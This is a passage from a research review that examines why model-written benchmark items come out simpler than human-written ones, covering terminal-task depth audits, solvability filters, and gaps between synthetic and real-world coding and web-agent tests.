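With no turn limit, a model usually takes several times as many turns as the task's depth. Across the six datasets, DeepSeek took 6 to 10 turns on 170 of the solved tasks, and 96 of those had a depth of 1.

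Turn counts also vary with the model and the agent software. Ivison and colleagues report an average of 16.3 turns for TMax, and Shi and colleagues report 11.14 using different agent software. Huang and colleagues measured 6.4 on a sample that leaned towards tasks models can solve.

A high turn count also doesn't mean that a task is hard. In tests by Ivison and colleagues, Gemini-3-Flash averaged 15.7 turns on Endless Terminals, another generated dataset, and 16.3 on TMax, but its single-attempt pass rate was 92% on Endless Terminals and 42% on TMax.

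### Do deeper tasks defeat more models?

If depth measures something important, deeper tasks should have lower pass rates even when the amount of work is the same. Huang and colleagues tested this with rank partial correlations. They ranked the tasks by pass rate, depth and work, then measured how closely the pass-rate and depth rankings agreed after accounting for work. A value of −1 would mean greater depth always went with a lower pass rate, and 0 would mean no relationship.

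On the 105 solved human-curated tasks, depth correlated negatively with other models' published pass rates (−0.31), and the correlation was stronger on Terminal-Bench alone (−0.49). After controlling for depth, the number of turns had almost no correlation with pass rates (+0.06). Only tasks with both high depth and high work were clearly harder than the rest.

Some of the correlation could be an artefact. If DeepSeek often fails a task for reasons unrelated to depth, it may fail even when the turn limit is high enough, making the task look deeper than it is. Such a task would probably also be hard for other models. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only tasks that DeepSeek had solved in both of its attempts without a turn limit. The correlation for human-curated tasks strengthened to −0.43.

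Depth also tends to rise with human ratings of difficulty. The people who write Terminal-Bench tasks rate them as easy, medium or hard, and these ratings had a correlation of +0.55 with depth after the researchers accounted for work. Nine of the 11 sampled tasks rated hard had a depth of at least 2, compared with 8 of the other 28.

Labels that generation pipelines assign are much less informative. Their correlation with pass rate was only −0.07 to −0.11 in the three synthetic datasets with usable labels, compared with −0.46 for the Terminal-Bench authors' ratings. The pipeline labels record the complexity specified to the generator, which in TMax, for example, ranges from a few commands to between 30 and 60, and the generated task may not match it.

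The tests comparing depth with pass rates did not include the four existing synthetic datasets, so it is still an assumption that depth matters in the same way for them.

### Are human-curated tasks any deeper?

The audit is weak evidence that models write shallower tasks than people. Both human-curated datasets have a median depth of 1, and 90% of their solved tasks took three turns or fewer. Depth was at least 5 in 11 of 105 human-curated tasks (10%) and 18 of 296 synthetic tasks (6%), a difference that could be due to chance. RST supplied 12 of those 18 synthetic tasks, and 21% of its tasks were that deep, about twice the share in either human-curated dataset.

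The lack of depth estimates for unsolved tasks is a larger problem. DeepSeek failed about three-quarters of the FACET tasks and 71% of the RST tasks, so the audit leaves out most of both samples. If none of the unsolved tasks were deep, the share of deep tasks would be 3% for the synthetic datasets and 9% for the human-curated ones. If all of them were deep, the shares would be 54% for the synthetic datasets and 24% for the human-curated ones. The synthetic datasets could therefore be either shallower or deeper overall than the human-curated ones.

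The failures reported in the dataset papers suggest that the unsolved tasks in FACET and RST are different. In FACET, 54% of failed runs missed only one or two checks, often because of a wrong value or a missing secondary file. An agent can fail that way on a task with many requirements but few dependent steps.

Failed attempts at late RST tasks fell much further short. Between the first and last rounds, the median solution grew from 67 lines to 374, and the share of tasks that DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved within four attempts fell from 90% to 2.5%. In the last round, only 1.2% of its failed attempts passed at least three-quarters of the checks. Li and colleagues also report that successful runs by GPT-5.6 Sol on late-round tasks took more than 100 steps. Some of these tasks may well be deep, although we can't establish that from a step count. Huang and colleagues probably measured few of them,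 because they also excluded every family of RST tasks in which a weaker model had never succeeded.

The audit doesn't isolate the effect of authorship either. For TerminalWorld, a model inferred each instruction from a recording and extracted the solution, an agent built the environment and wrote the tests, and people then reviewed the results. This dataset accounts for 68 of the 105 solved human-curated tasks, and its short solutions explain much of the difference in work. The median solution is 11 lines for TerminalWorld-Verified, 25 for SETA and 44 for Terminal-Bench. The synthetic datasets also contain human material. SETA starts from real questions and answers, and RST's original tasks came from TerminalWorld. Only the 37 solved Terminal-Bench tasks can show what people produce when they write the tasks themselves.

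The audit gives much better support to the narrower conclusion that a long solution or a high turn count does not show that a task has many dependent steps.

### Writing each segment after carrying it out

When Huang and colleagues looked at the few deep human-curated tasks, they found that agents spent some turns waiting or reading long outputs. They spent others recovering from surprises in real software, such as the default settings of a particular version, an outdated command syntax or a truncated file. In a system with several components, fixing one such problem often exposes the next. The researchers built a generation method that looks for these surprises. (Other methods for making generated tasks harder come later.)

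The method starts from an existing software environment, usually one from TerminalWorld. A model selects environments that contain real, preferably uncommon software with several interacting components. A generation agent then explores the environment, chooses an overall goal and divides it into segments, usually six.

For each segment, the agent writes an instruction and carries it out. It then writes the reference solution and the checks, based on what the software actually did. The next segment starts from the resulting state. Each segment must contain a key step, where the usual approach fails and only running the commands reveals why. The checks should fail if a solver omits the key step, and the next segment must use something that step produced. The instruction states the goal and what the checks will examine, but does not warn about the problem. The pipeline accepts a task if the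 whole reference solution passes every check in a fresh copy of the environment.

In one task, the solver must build a plugin for virtual private networks, make it work with the installed version of another program, package it and move it to a new location. In the third segment, the solver successfully copies the plugin into the directory for the new version, but the program looks for plugins somewhere else. The solver discovers this only by trying to load the plugin. In the fourth segment, the solver puts the corrected files into an archive that unpacks without an error but doesn't work elsewhere, because some files still refer to their original location. The task has a depth of 40, although its reference solution is only 162 lines long.

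### How deep are the new tasks?

The pipeline produced 105 tasks from 136 environments for $113.66, or about $1.08 per task, excluding the cost of measuring depth and testing models. Li and colleagues put the cost of an RST task at about $0.05.

The 54 tasks that DeepSeek solved had a median depth of 40 and a median work of 315 lines, both higher than in any of the six existing datasets. None of the 54 had a depth below 10. Without a turn limit, the median number of turns was 45, close to the median depth.

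Some of this depth could have come from the environments, or from giving the solver one segment at a time. To test the first possibility, the researchers compared 35 new tasks with the original tasks from the same environments. Every new task was deeper than its original counterpart and had a depth of at least 20, while most of the original tasks had a depth of 1.

To test the second, they merged the segments of 25 tasks into single instructions. Depth did not fall for 17 of the 25, but DeepSeek could no longer solve nine of those within the original limit, perhaps because a long combined instruction is harder to follow. Seven of the other eight dropped by one level on the list of limits, which at these depths usually means half as many turns. None of the merged tasks became shallow.

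The researchers also removed key steps from the reference solutions. The checks for the same segment then failed in 99% of cases, and the checks for the next segment failed in 84%. Most segments therefore depend on the one before, but about one in six did not need the missing step.

A model wrote all of these tasks, so model-written tasks can have many dependent steps when the generator works in real software and has to respond to the results of its actions. It is less certain that every task is valid. Replaying the reference solution proves that a task is possible, but not that its instruction is clear, and tasks did not need human review to be accepted. All six tested models failed the same 29 of the 90 tasks for which they all had results, and some of those 29 may be faulty as well as hard.

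### Six models and a fine-tuned one

Each of the six models attempted every task twice without a stated turn limit. The last column shows the average share of segments a model completed before its first failure.

| Model | Tasks completed | Segments completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 47% | 70% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 40% | 64% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 30% | 50% |
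| GPT-6 Luna | 20% | 43% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 17% | 38% |

The figures for the top two models leave out some tasks, mostly related to security. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had no valid result on 15 tasks and GPT-6.1 Sol on 7, mainly because their providers' safety systems refused the requests.

Small differences in reliability compound over a long task. If a model completes each segment with probability p, it completes a six-segment run with probability p⁶. Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed about 88% of the segments it reached and GLM about 74%. At these rates, they would finish about 46% (0.88⁶) and 16% (0.74⁶) of six-segment runs, which is close to the shares they actually finished.

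Some failures occurred because the model never read the output. One task asked for five operations in a fixed order, with a log of the results. GPT-6 Luna sent all five commands in one turn. The first command asked for confirmation and took the following commands as its input, so the log recorded the operations in the wrong order. The model declared the segment finished without checking. Not reading the output would have done no harm on a task with a depth of 1.

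Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 1,272 runs from their tasks. Its pass rate rose from 2.6% to 4.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and from 3.4% to 9.1% on OpenThoughts-TBLite, another command-line benchmark. Both benchmarks give the whole task in one instruction, so the training helped even on tasks that aren't split into segments. But the fine-tuned model was compared only with the same model before fine-tuning. The runs came from six more capable models, and imitating them on shallow tasks might have helped as much. Isolating the effect of depth would require fine-tuning a second copy on the same amount of text from shallow tasks.

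## Why does model-written data come out simpler?

Researchers have proposed several reasons why models might write simpler items than people do. The easiest to demonstrate is the use of filters that keep only items a model can solve, because their effect follows from arithmetic. The evidence for the other explanations is less direct, and much of it comes from older models or from texts that aren't test items.

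### Copying from the source

A model that writes a question about a passage has the passage in its input, which makes the passage's words more likely to appear in the question. If the question and its answer both reuse the wording of one sentence, a solver can find that sentence by matching words. A solver can do this with the question "What were the exceptions?", about the fire that spared Parsons's guitar.

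Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, measured how much wording writers reuse. They took eight existing datasets, four with claims to check against an evidence text and four with questions about one. For each existing example, they gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the same evidence text along with three sample items, and had it write a new claim or a new question and answer. They then compared each text x, human-written or synthetic, with every sentence s in its evidence text E, and kept the highest score:

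overlap(x) = max over s in E of BLEU(x, s).

BLEU measures how many of the words and short phrases in one text also occur in another. Comparing with single sentences makes sense because a writer usually copies a phrase from one place.

The overlap was generally higher for the synthetic texts. Ashok and May conclude that people are more likely to rephrase the evidence or use different vocabulary. They show the result only as plots, so it's hard to tell the size of the difference. Some of it may be due to length, since BLEU normally penalises a text for being shorter than its reference, and the human-written questions were shorter than the synthetic ones. Length is a weaker explanation for the claims, which Ashok and May describe as comparable in length.

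Shared wording also doesn't prove that a question is simple. A question about how many more people lived in one town than another can reuse nearly every word of a passage and still require subtraction. The answers to the human-written questions were overwhelmingly likely to lie near the start of the text, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's questions drew on more varied parts of it. A solver that looked only at the opening sentences would therefore do better on the human-written questions.

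### Following the specification literally

Most generation pipelines start from a specification and then check that each item follows it. People interpret the same specification differently, and some of their interpretations may produce harder questions. Gill and colleagues' outside judges noticed such departures from the specification in the crowdworkers' questions. A pipeline that rejects every departure removes inventive questions as well as mistaken ones.

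Some evidence suggests that cleaning up items makes them easier. *InfoSynth* (2026) describes a method for generating programming problems that ends with a clean-up step, in which a model settles ambiguous edge cases and sometimes shortens the wording. This step raised accuracy by 5–15% for most of the models tested. In a manual check of 100 problems per dataset, the core question was unchanged in every problem, so the items became easier without becoming less complex.

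Whether this is a loss depends on what the test is for. An item with two defensible answers is invalid, and fixing it makes the score more accurate. But people's requests at work are often ambiguous, and finding out what they want is part of the job. A test with only fully specified items can't measure how well a model does this.

Literal compliance can't fully explain the simplicity, because a specification can ask for complexity, and a generator that followed it literally would then write complex items. There must be a further reason, such as a specification that doesn't mention complexity or a generator that can't produce it. Huang and colleagues found a weak link between pipelines' difficulty labels and actual pass rates in command-line tasks, which suggests that generators often fail to produce complexity when asked. A more direct test of the literal-compliance explanation would compare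 solvers' scores on human-written questions that keep to the specification with their scores on valid questions that stretch it.

### A preference for typical outputs

After their initial training, most models go through preference training, in which people compare responses and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that annotators tend to prefer the response to which an untuned model assigns a higher probability, even when both responses are equally correct. Collecting more preferences doesn't remove this bias, because a model that learned the annotators' preferences perfectly would learn the bias too. If the most typical questions in a field are simple, the bias would lead models to write simple questions.

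Tuned models can be very repetitive. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when models had to choose at random between equally likely options, more than 94% of calls returned the same one. On some prompts, the favoured option led by more than 14 units on a natural-logarithm scale, or odds of at least e¹⁴ (about 1.2 million) to 1. Developers often raise the sampling temperature to get more variety. This divides the lead by the temperature, but a temperature of 2 would still leave odds of about 1,100 (e⁷) to 1.

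Choosing an option is much simpler than writing a question, though. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* also found the opposite effect on some datasets, where some models produced more varied outputs than the data they should match.

When Ashok and May let GPT-3.5 Turbo choose whether to write true or false claims, about 90% of its claims were true, compared with 33–60% in the original datasets. This would have made the test easier, because a solver that always answered "true" would score about 90%. They corrected the imbalance by requesting true and false claims separately and showing the model only examples of the requested kind. Developers can often remove such a bias once they know about it.

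*Eye of Judgement* (Martynov, Mordasheva et al., 2025) compared expert-written instructions with synthetic ones on a larger scale. Experts wrote 2,100 instructions from scratch for POLLUX, a Russian-language test. To train automatic graders, the researchers had DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and o3-mini write 78,000 instructions for the same task types and difficulty levels. They kept 26,000 after removing near-duplicates and texts that weren't in Russian. The table shows the average instruction length in characters for five of the 35 task types.

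| Task type | Expert-written | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a literary text | 75 | 906 |
| Planning a text | 155 | 1,307 |
| Editing | 832 | 939 |
| Summarising | 3,297 | 955 |
| Objective text analysis | 4,319 | 1,231 |

An expert's request for a story may be one line long, while a request for a summary has to include the text to summarise. The average length of the experts' requests ranged from 75 to 4,319 characters across task types, while the models' averages stayed between 536 and 1,724. The shorter synthetic summary tasks are probably simpler, since there is less text to understand and condense, but the longer synthetic story requests may add requirements and make those tasks more complex.

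Martynov and colleagues also describe the synthetic instructions as formal and "examination-style", whereas the experts' instructions read more like real requests. But the two sets scored similarly on dataset-wide measures of diversity, and the synthetic set had a slightly more varied vocabulary. Within most task types, the synthetic instructions repeated phrases more often, though in programming and science exercises the experts' instructions did. The comparison within types is not quite fair because the synthetic set had far more instructions per type, and so more chances to repeat a phrase.

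In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026) had three small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters each, rewrite millions of real hospital notes to test whether the models lost specialist content. The concepts missing from the rewritten notes often concerned parts of the body or medical devices. The added concepts more often concerned general processes and attributes, although drugs and other substances were also among the most common additions.

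The researchers then trained programs to make predictions from either the original or the rewritten notes. Programs using the rewritten notes did about as well as those using the originals at predicting death in hospital, readmission and a broad billing category. They scored 4–10% lower at assigning detailed diagnosis codes, of which there were about 8,000.

The lost detail may come mainly from the models' difficulty handling long inputs rather than from a preference for typical language, which would call for a different remedy. When the models rewrote the notes in chunks of about 150 words, most of the gap in diagnosis coding disappeared. In a separate check, Llama's rewrites of long notes kept only 31% of the facts in the originals, compared with 79% when it worked in chunks.

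Preference training could even increase complexity. Balepur, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Question Answering*, suspect that it encourages models to attempt questions that are too complex for them, because users tend to favour complex answers, even wrong ones.

### Content without relations

A complex item needs parts that depend on one another. A model might generate all the right parts but fail to connect them, which would leave the item simpler.

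Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026) measure this most directly in *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*. An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is safe, secure or compliant with a regulation. It breaks a main claim into smaller claims and links each one to evidence. The researchers compared cases generated by GPT-4o with human-written ones, treating the claims and pieces of evidence as elements and the support between them as links.

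They first matched the elements in pairs, choosing the pairs that gave the highest total similarity. If H is the set of human-written elements and M is the set of matched pairs, then

element recall = |M| / |H|.

Link recall is the share of human-written links between matched elements that also appear in the generated case. The cases came from two earlier studies.

| Source of cases | Human-written cases | Generated cases | Element recall | Link recall |
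|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sivakumar and colleagues | 2 | 32 | 99% | 17% |
| Odu and colleagues | 5 | 185 | 75% | 53% |

Ikhwantri and Marijan conclude that the generated cases capture content more reliably than structure. Their figures seem to show this, but they have serious problems. There were only seven human-written cases, and the generated cases originally had no links, so the researchers had GPT-4o infer them in a separate step. A model that wrote the argument and its links together might have done better.

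The measure of element recall is also doubtful. The published definition sets no minimum similarity for a match, so two unrelated elements can count as a pair. Recall would then depend mainly on how many elements the model wrote. In the cases from Odu and colleagues, the generated versions averaged 17.1 elements and the human-written ones 24.2. Pairing every generated element with something would give a recall of about 71%, close to the reported 75%. In the other set, the generated cases had more elements than the human-written ones, so nearly every human-written element could be paired. The average text similarity was only 0.04 and 0.10 in the two sets, where 1 is a perfect match. If many pairs are spurious, the links between them will also fail to match, and the low link recall is weak evidence of how well the model reproduces relations.

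Studies of failed generation support the explanation better. *InfoSynth* analyzed the problems that its filters rejected and found that models struggled with interacting constraints and with keeping a whole problem consistent. The models tended to fix local errors without reconsidering the overall structure. If interacting parts cause more errors, the items that pass checking will tend to have fewer interacting parts.

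### Writing from memory

A model that writes a whole task in one pass can draw only on what it has already learned about the system it describes. It can't discover new problems, such as the unexpected behavior in real software that made some human-curated command-line tasks deep.

Huang and colleagues' generator wrote deep tasks while working in real software, which is the best evidence that running the software matters. But their method had other requirements that could also have added depth, such as an unexpected obstacle in every segment. To isolate the effect of running the software, researchers would have to keep those requirements and let the generator write the whole task before running anything.

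Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Scientific Interest Profiling Using Large Language Models*, offer a looser comparison between writers with and without direct experience of their subject. They had GPT-4o-mini write profiles of medical researchers from their publications, then compared 167 of these with profiles the researchers had written themselves. The researchers' own profiles contained 192 concepts missing from the generated ones. People may know things about their work that are hard to extract from their publications. However, the model saw only abstracts or subject headings, so some of those concepts may not have been in its input.

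Tasks written from memory can still be realistic. The experts who wrote the POLLUX instructions were not allowed to consult books or websites, yet Martynov and colleagues found these instructions closer to real requests than model-written ones. The experts could draw on years of work as editors, translators or scientists. Such experience may matter more than having the real system at hand.

### Filters that keep what models can solve

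Developers need to know that a generated item has a correct answer. They often check by having a model attempt the item several times and keeping the item only if the attempts succeed. This removes many faulty items, but it also removes hard ones, because both can have a pass rate near zero.

Suppose a generator has written 60 easy, 30 medium and 10 hard items, all of them valid, with pass rates of 0.95, 0.6 and 0.2. The average pass rate is

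(60 × 0.95 + 30 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.2) / 100 = 77%.

Now suppose the developer keeps an item only if the model answers it correctly three times out of three. If the attempts are independent, an item with pass rate p survives with probability p³. The expected numbers of survivors are

- 60 × 0.95³ = 51.4 easy items
- 30 × 0.6³ = 6.5 medium items
- 10 × 0.2³ = 0.08 hard items

The average pass rate on new attempts at the surviving items is

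(51.4 × 0.95 + 6.5 × 0.6 + 0.08 × 0.2) / 58.0 = 91%.

The score has risen by 14 points although the model hasn't improved and no item has changed. Hard items made up a tenth of the original set and have almost disappeared from the new one.

Other rules have very different effects on the same 100 items, as the next table shows.

| Rule for keeping an item | Items kept | Hard items kept | Average pass rate |
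|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 100 | 10 | 77% |
| Correct three times out of three | 58 | 0.1 | 91% |
| Correct at least once in three attempts | 93 | 4.9 | 80% |
| Correct once or twice in three attempts | 35 | 4.8 | 63% |
| Wrong in both of two attempts | 11 | 6.4 | 38% |

Developers use rules of all these kinds. *MindLoom* (2026) describes a method for generating training questions that discards any question a model gets wrong in all three attempts, because that leaves no verified answer to train on. This rule corresponds to the third row, where the average rises only slightly but half of the hard items are lost.

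Training pipelines often discard easy items as well. *SwS* (2025) reports a method that keeps problems with a pass rate between 25% and 75%, which was nearly 35% of those generated. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a stricter rule, which removed a question from a collected pool if either of two models could solve it. That is close to the last row of the table. Filtering therefore makes a dataset easier only when the rule favours items that models solve. A rule that favours items they fail needs another way to establish the right answer, or it will fill the dataset with faulty items.

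The calculation also assumes that the same model does the filtering and takes the test. A different model's score will rise less, unless it finds the same items hard.

Some filters use a model to judge whether an item is solvable, instead of counting how often the model solves it, and this can cause a similar loss. In *CoDiQ*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026) generated mathematics and programming questions by repeatedly asking a model to make a question harder. Another model, Qwen3-32B, rejected the ones it judged unsolvable. Three experts then reviewed a sample of 200 accepted and rejected questions, and found that 82% of the accepted questions and 10% of the rejected ones were sound. The wrongly rejected questions were solvable but too hard for Qwen3-32B, a problem Peng and colleagues call the "Verifier Paradox". The finding rests on fewer than 20 questions, but it shows how a checker's ability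 can limit the difficulty of a dataset.

Human reviewers can make the same mistake. In *Agentic Retrieval and Reinforcement Learned Equation Chains* (2026), a study of generated physics problems, evaluators sometimes rated challenging but solvable problems as unsolvable.

### Can a model write a question it cannot answer?

In one sense, a model's ability doesn't limit the difficulty of the questions it writes, because it can write questions that it can't answer. *Ask-E* (Pratt, Park and colleagues, 2026) points out that writing an impossible question takes no skill, such as one that asks the solver to guess a number between one and a million. But a useful question also needs a known answer and some chance that a capable solver will find it.

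A writer can sometimes meet these conditions by working backwards from the answer. Someone who multiplies two large prime numbers can ask for the factors of the product and already know them, even without being able to factor it. Likewise, a model that inserts a bug into a working program has the original program as its reference answer. A model's ability to solve problems limits it more when it has to derive the answer from the finished question.

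*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) tested whether models understand what they write. People, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did 13 language tasks in two forms, writing a response and choosing the correct one from several candidates. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one model did better than people at writing responses but worse than people at choosing them. When the wrong candidates were obviously off topic, GPT-4 chose the right summary of an article every time. When they were wrong in subtle ways, its accuracy fell to 19%. A model that can write a response therefore can't necessarily judge whether it is correct, which is a problem if the model also has to supply the answer key.

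Balepur and colleagues gave 16 models answers and had them write a question to fit each one, then tested whether each model could answer its own questions. When the answer was a number, the models were much worse at writing valid questions than at answering existing ones. Asked for a question whose answer is 488, GPT-4 wrote one about the sum of the first eight prime numbers, which is 77, and then answered it correctly.

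Missing knowledge doesn't fully explain this kind of failure, since Claude Opus produced an invalid question and then answered it correctly in 33% of cases. For answers that were names or other text, most models were slightly better at writing questions than at answering them.

The invalid number questions often needed several steps, while the valid ones more often needed a single calculation or fact. A pipeline that discards invalid questions would therefore discard multi-step ones most often, even if the generator had tried to write a complex test. This result may not hold for current models, because GPT-4o was already fairly consistent in 2024 and the experiment didn't let models revise their questions after checking them.

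Pratt and colleagues measured how well newer models can write questions of a particular difficulty. In each session, a model gave a pair of solvers four trial mathematics questions, saw summaries of their responses, and then wrote a final question. The model succeeded if exactly one solver got the final question right. Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied the reference answer, and a question counted only if Gemini's three attempts agreed. The researchers ran ten sessions with each of 190 pairs of solvers.

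| Question writer | Sessions in which exactly one solver succeeded |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 37.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 37.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 27.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 25.2% |

The less successful generators wrote more questions that were too easy. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to write questions that were too easy when both solvers were strong, though its questions were too hard when both were weak. This supports the idea that a generator's questions are too easy when the target difficulty is near the limit of its ability.

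The success rates are hard to interpret as grades, because chance limits how high they can go. If the two solvers have pass rates a and b on a question, the probability that exactly one succeeds is

a(1 − b) + b(1 − a).

This is 68% for a well-aimed question with pass rates of 0.8 and 0.2, and 50% for a question that doesn't separate the solvers, with pass rates of 0.5 for both. A score of 44.9% is therefore closer to the practical maximum than it seems, and some successes don't reflect a real difference between the solvers.

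Peng and colleagues also expected a "generator capacity ceiling", meaning that a model would struggle to write valid questions much harder than those it can reliably solve. Larger models did generally produce harder solvable questions. But an 8-billion-parameter model that they trained specifically to write hard questions scored 58.5 on their 100-point difficulty scale, while a model four times its size without that training scored 54.8. The ceiling therefore depends on training as well as general ability.

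### Cases where model-written text is not simpler

Model-written sentences don't appear to be simpler than human ones. Liang and colleagues drew a tree for each sentence in the research profiles, linking each word to the word it depends on grammatically. The maximum depth of these trees didn't differ significantly between human-written and generated profiles. The average path length was 3.79 in the human-written profiles, 3.85 in those generated from subject headings and 4.20 in those generated from abstracts. The rewritten hospital notes also had longer sentences than the originals and required a higher reading level, even though they contained fewer medical details.

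These measures don't count the reasoning steps needed to answer a question. The passage may state the answer to a grammatically elaborate question outright, and a short question may require a long proof. The measures do show that model-written text is not simpler in every respect, and they are a reason not to judge an item's complexity by how it reads.

Some generated problems also seem to be harder than human-written ones. *ScaleDiff* (2025) describes a generator built to write difficult mathematics problems. A model classified about 88% of the generator's problems as difficult, and their solutions tended to be longer than those for the difficult problems in the original data. Peng and colleagues gave their own questions a difficulty score of 87.1, compared with 51.5 for questions from the AIME mathematics exam.

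In both studies, the evidence of difficulty came from models. Experts reviewed Peng and colleagues' questions for clarity, completeness and validity, and rejected 18% of those the pipeline had accepted. A model can rate a faulty question as difficult and produce a long attempted solution, so these scores probably overstate how hard the valid questions are. However, faults probably do not explain the whole gap with AIME, since most of the questions were sound.

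## How far do synthetic tests overstate performance on real work?

Artificial tests can greatly overstate performance on real work. In one comparison of programming tests, models scored about 50 points higher on invented tasks than on real ones. Most comparisons change several things at once, so it is harder to tell how much of the overstatement comes from a model having written the test. The main exception is tests with simulated users, where researchers kept the agent and the tasks fixed and replaced the model playing the customer with people.

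### How the mix of tasks changes a score

A test can overstate performance even if every item in it is fair. Suppose a model completes 95% of shallow tasks, which need few dependent steps, and 40% of deep ones. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) If 94% of a test's tasks are shallow, the model's expected score is

0.94 × 95% + 0.06 × 40% = 92%.

If only 60% of the tasks in someone's job are shallow, the model's expected success rate at work is

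0.60 × 95% + 0.40 × 40% = 73%.

The test overstates performance by 19 points, although the model is exactly as good at each kind of task in both places. In general, the overstatement is

(s_test − s_work) × (p_shallow − p_deep),

where s is the share of shallow tasks and p is the pass rate. A model that completed 80% of deep tasks would lose only 5 points between the same test and the same job. The gap therefore shrinks as models get better at deep tasks, even if nobody improves the test.

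In the depth audit by Huang and colleagues, models could finish 94% of the solved synthetic tasks within three turns, so a test this shallow is realistic. The 60% figure is a guess, because the audit did not cover ordinary work.

An evaluator who knows the mix of tasks at work can correct for this effect by giving deep tasks more weight. Reweighting doesn't help if the real tasks differ in kind from the test tasks. Suppose even the shallow tasks at work require knowledge of a company's own software, which the test never covers, and the model completes only 70% of them. Its success rate at work then falls to 58%, and reweighting the test results would not reveal the drop.

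### Invented classes and real ones

The largest gap appears in tests of whether models can write Python classes, which bundle data with the functions that work on it. ClassEval, the artificial test, has 100 hand-written classes. Rahman and colleagues collected 400 classes from open-source projects to make a second test, RealClassEval, and ran seven models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, on both.

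For each class, a model received a skeleton with each method's name and inputs and the original developers' documentation, and had to write the whole class in one pass. The score for a class was the share of its tests that the model's code passed. The models averaged 84–89% on ClassEval and 25–34% on the real classes.

Memorising code doesn't seem to have helped the models on the real classes. Half of the classes came from a dataset that model developers often train on, and half from projects that began after March 2025, too late for any of the models to have trained on. Six of the seven models did about equally well on both halves, and the difference for the seventh was negligible. Memorisation could still have raised the scores on ClassEval, which came out in 2023.

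The models also failed in different ways on the two tests. The table shows the most common errors as a percentage of all failures.

| Error | What happened | ClassEval | Older real classes | Newer real classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssertionError | The code ran, but a check on the result failed | 71.8 | 5.3 | 17.6 |
| AttributeError | The code used a property or method that the object doesn't have | 2.1 | 49.4 | 45.7 |
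| TypeError | The code used the wrong kind of value | 2.3 | 22.1 | 23.8 |
| NameError | The code used a name that nothing had defined | 14.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

On ClassEval, failing code typically ran but gave a wrong result. On the real classes, it usually crashed because an object or value was not what the code required. These failures seem to differ in kind, so a different mix of ClassEval tasks would be unlikely to reproduce the pattern seen on the real classes.

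Models scored lower on the real classes partly because they were given each class without the rest of its project's code. One class that Rahman and colleagues use as an example works out which subdomain of a website a request is for. Its first method is a single call to get_domain, a function defined outside the class, and the documentation states only that the method returns the domain. A developer would search the project and find the function, but a model given only the class skeleton has to guess.

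The tests, which a tool called Pynguin generated automatically, may also have been stricter on the real classes. In a random selection the researchers read, the ClassEval tests mostly compared simple values, while those for real classes often checked details of data types or relied on outside software. A model's version might do the same job as the original and still fail such a check. But the tests were less thorough on the real classes, where they exercised 59% of the code's branches, compared with 93% on ClassEval.

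Rahman and colleagues tried to rule out some of these explanations statistically. Adjusting for how much of the code the tests exercised reduced the estimated effect of the dataset by only 3–4%. The effect was nearly as large among classes with few links to other classes as among those with many. This suggests dependencies are not the whole explanation, although a count of these links may miss a function such as get_domain. They acknowledge that no adjustment can remove the effect of hiding the repository, because they hid it for every class.

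Other kinds of information helped the models only a little. Full documentation raised pass rates by at most about 3 points compared with no documentation. Showing a model two similar classes from other projects raised them by about 4 points when the documentation was incomplete. Neither measure supplies the project's own code. Rahman and colleagues also point to RepoClassBench, an earlier benchmark that provides repository context. Models still scored 24–34% on its Python classes. The missing context might therefore matter less than it seems, but the two benchmarks use different tests and task descriptions.

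People wrote ClassEval, so this gap shows that an invented test can be far easier than real code even when no model writes it. It doesn't show how model-written tests compare. The gap probably exaggerates how much ClassEval overstates performance at work, because a developer or coding agent can normally read the rest of the project.

### A model-written test for web agents

WebVoyager, one of the most widely used tests for web agents (models that operate a browser), is largely model-written. Other researchers later built a human-curated alternative.

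He, Yao and colleagues (2024) made the 643 tasks in *WebVoyager*, which cover 15 websites, with a version of the Self-Instruct recipe. They first rewrote some tasks from Mind2Web, an earlier crowdsourced dataset. GPT-4 Turbo used these as examples to write about 100 more, and the researchers checked each one and rewrote it if necessary. GPT-4 Turbo then generated the remaining tasks using examples from the growing pool, and the researchers checked that these tasks were not repetitive and that the answers were on the websites.

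By early 2025, some developers were reporting success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) suspected that many of the tasks barely required an agent to use a website. They built a deliberately crude agent that writes a Google query, opens one of the results and looks for the answer there. It completed 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks.

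Their alternative, Online-Mind2Web, has 300 tasks on 136 websites. The researchers took 225 from Mind2Web and a related dataset, rewriting some, and wrote the other 75 themselves. They had to check the old tasks first because 47% of a sample from Mind2Web no longer worked or had outdated solutions. The crude agent completed 22% of 100 tasks sampled from the new test. The 29-point difference is more than four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

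The mix of tasks could explain much of this gap. Xue and colleagues classed tasks in the new test as easy if a person needed at most 5 steps, medium for 6 to 10, and hard for 11 or more. The crude agent completed nearly 50% of the easy tasks, 18% of the medium ones and 3% of the hard ones. Its WebVoyager score is close to its score on the easy tasks alone.

The researchers also ran six agents on Online-Mind2Web and had people judge every attempt. OpenAI's Operator completed 61% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56%. The other four completed between 28% and 31%.

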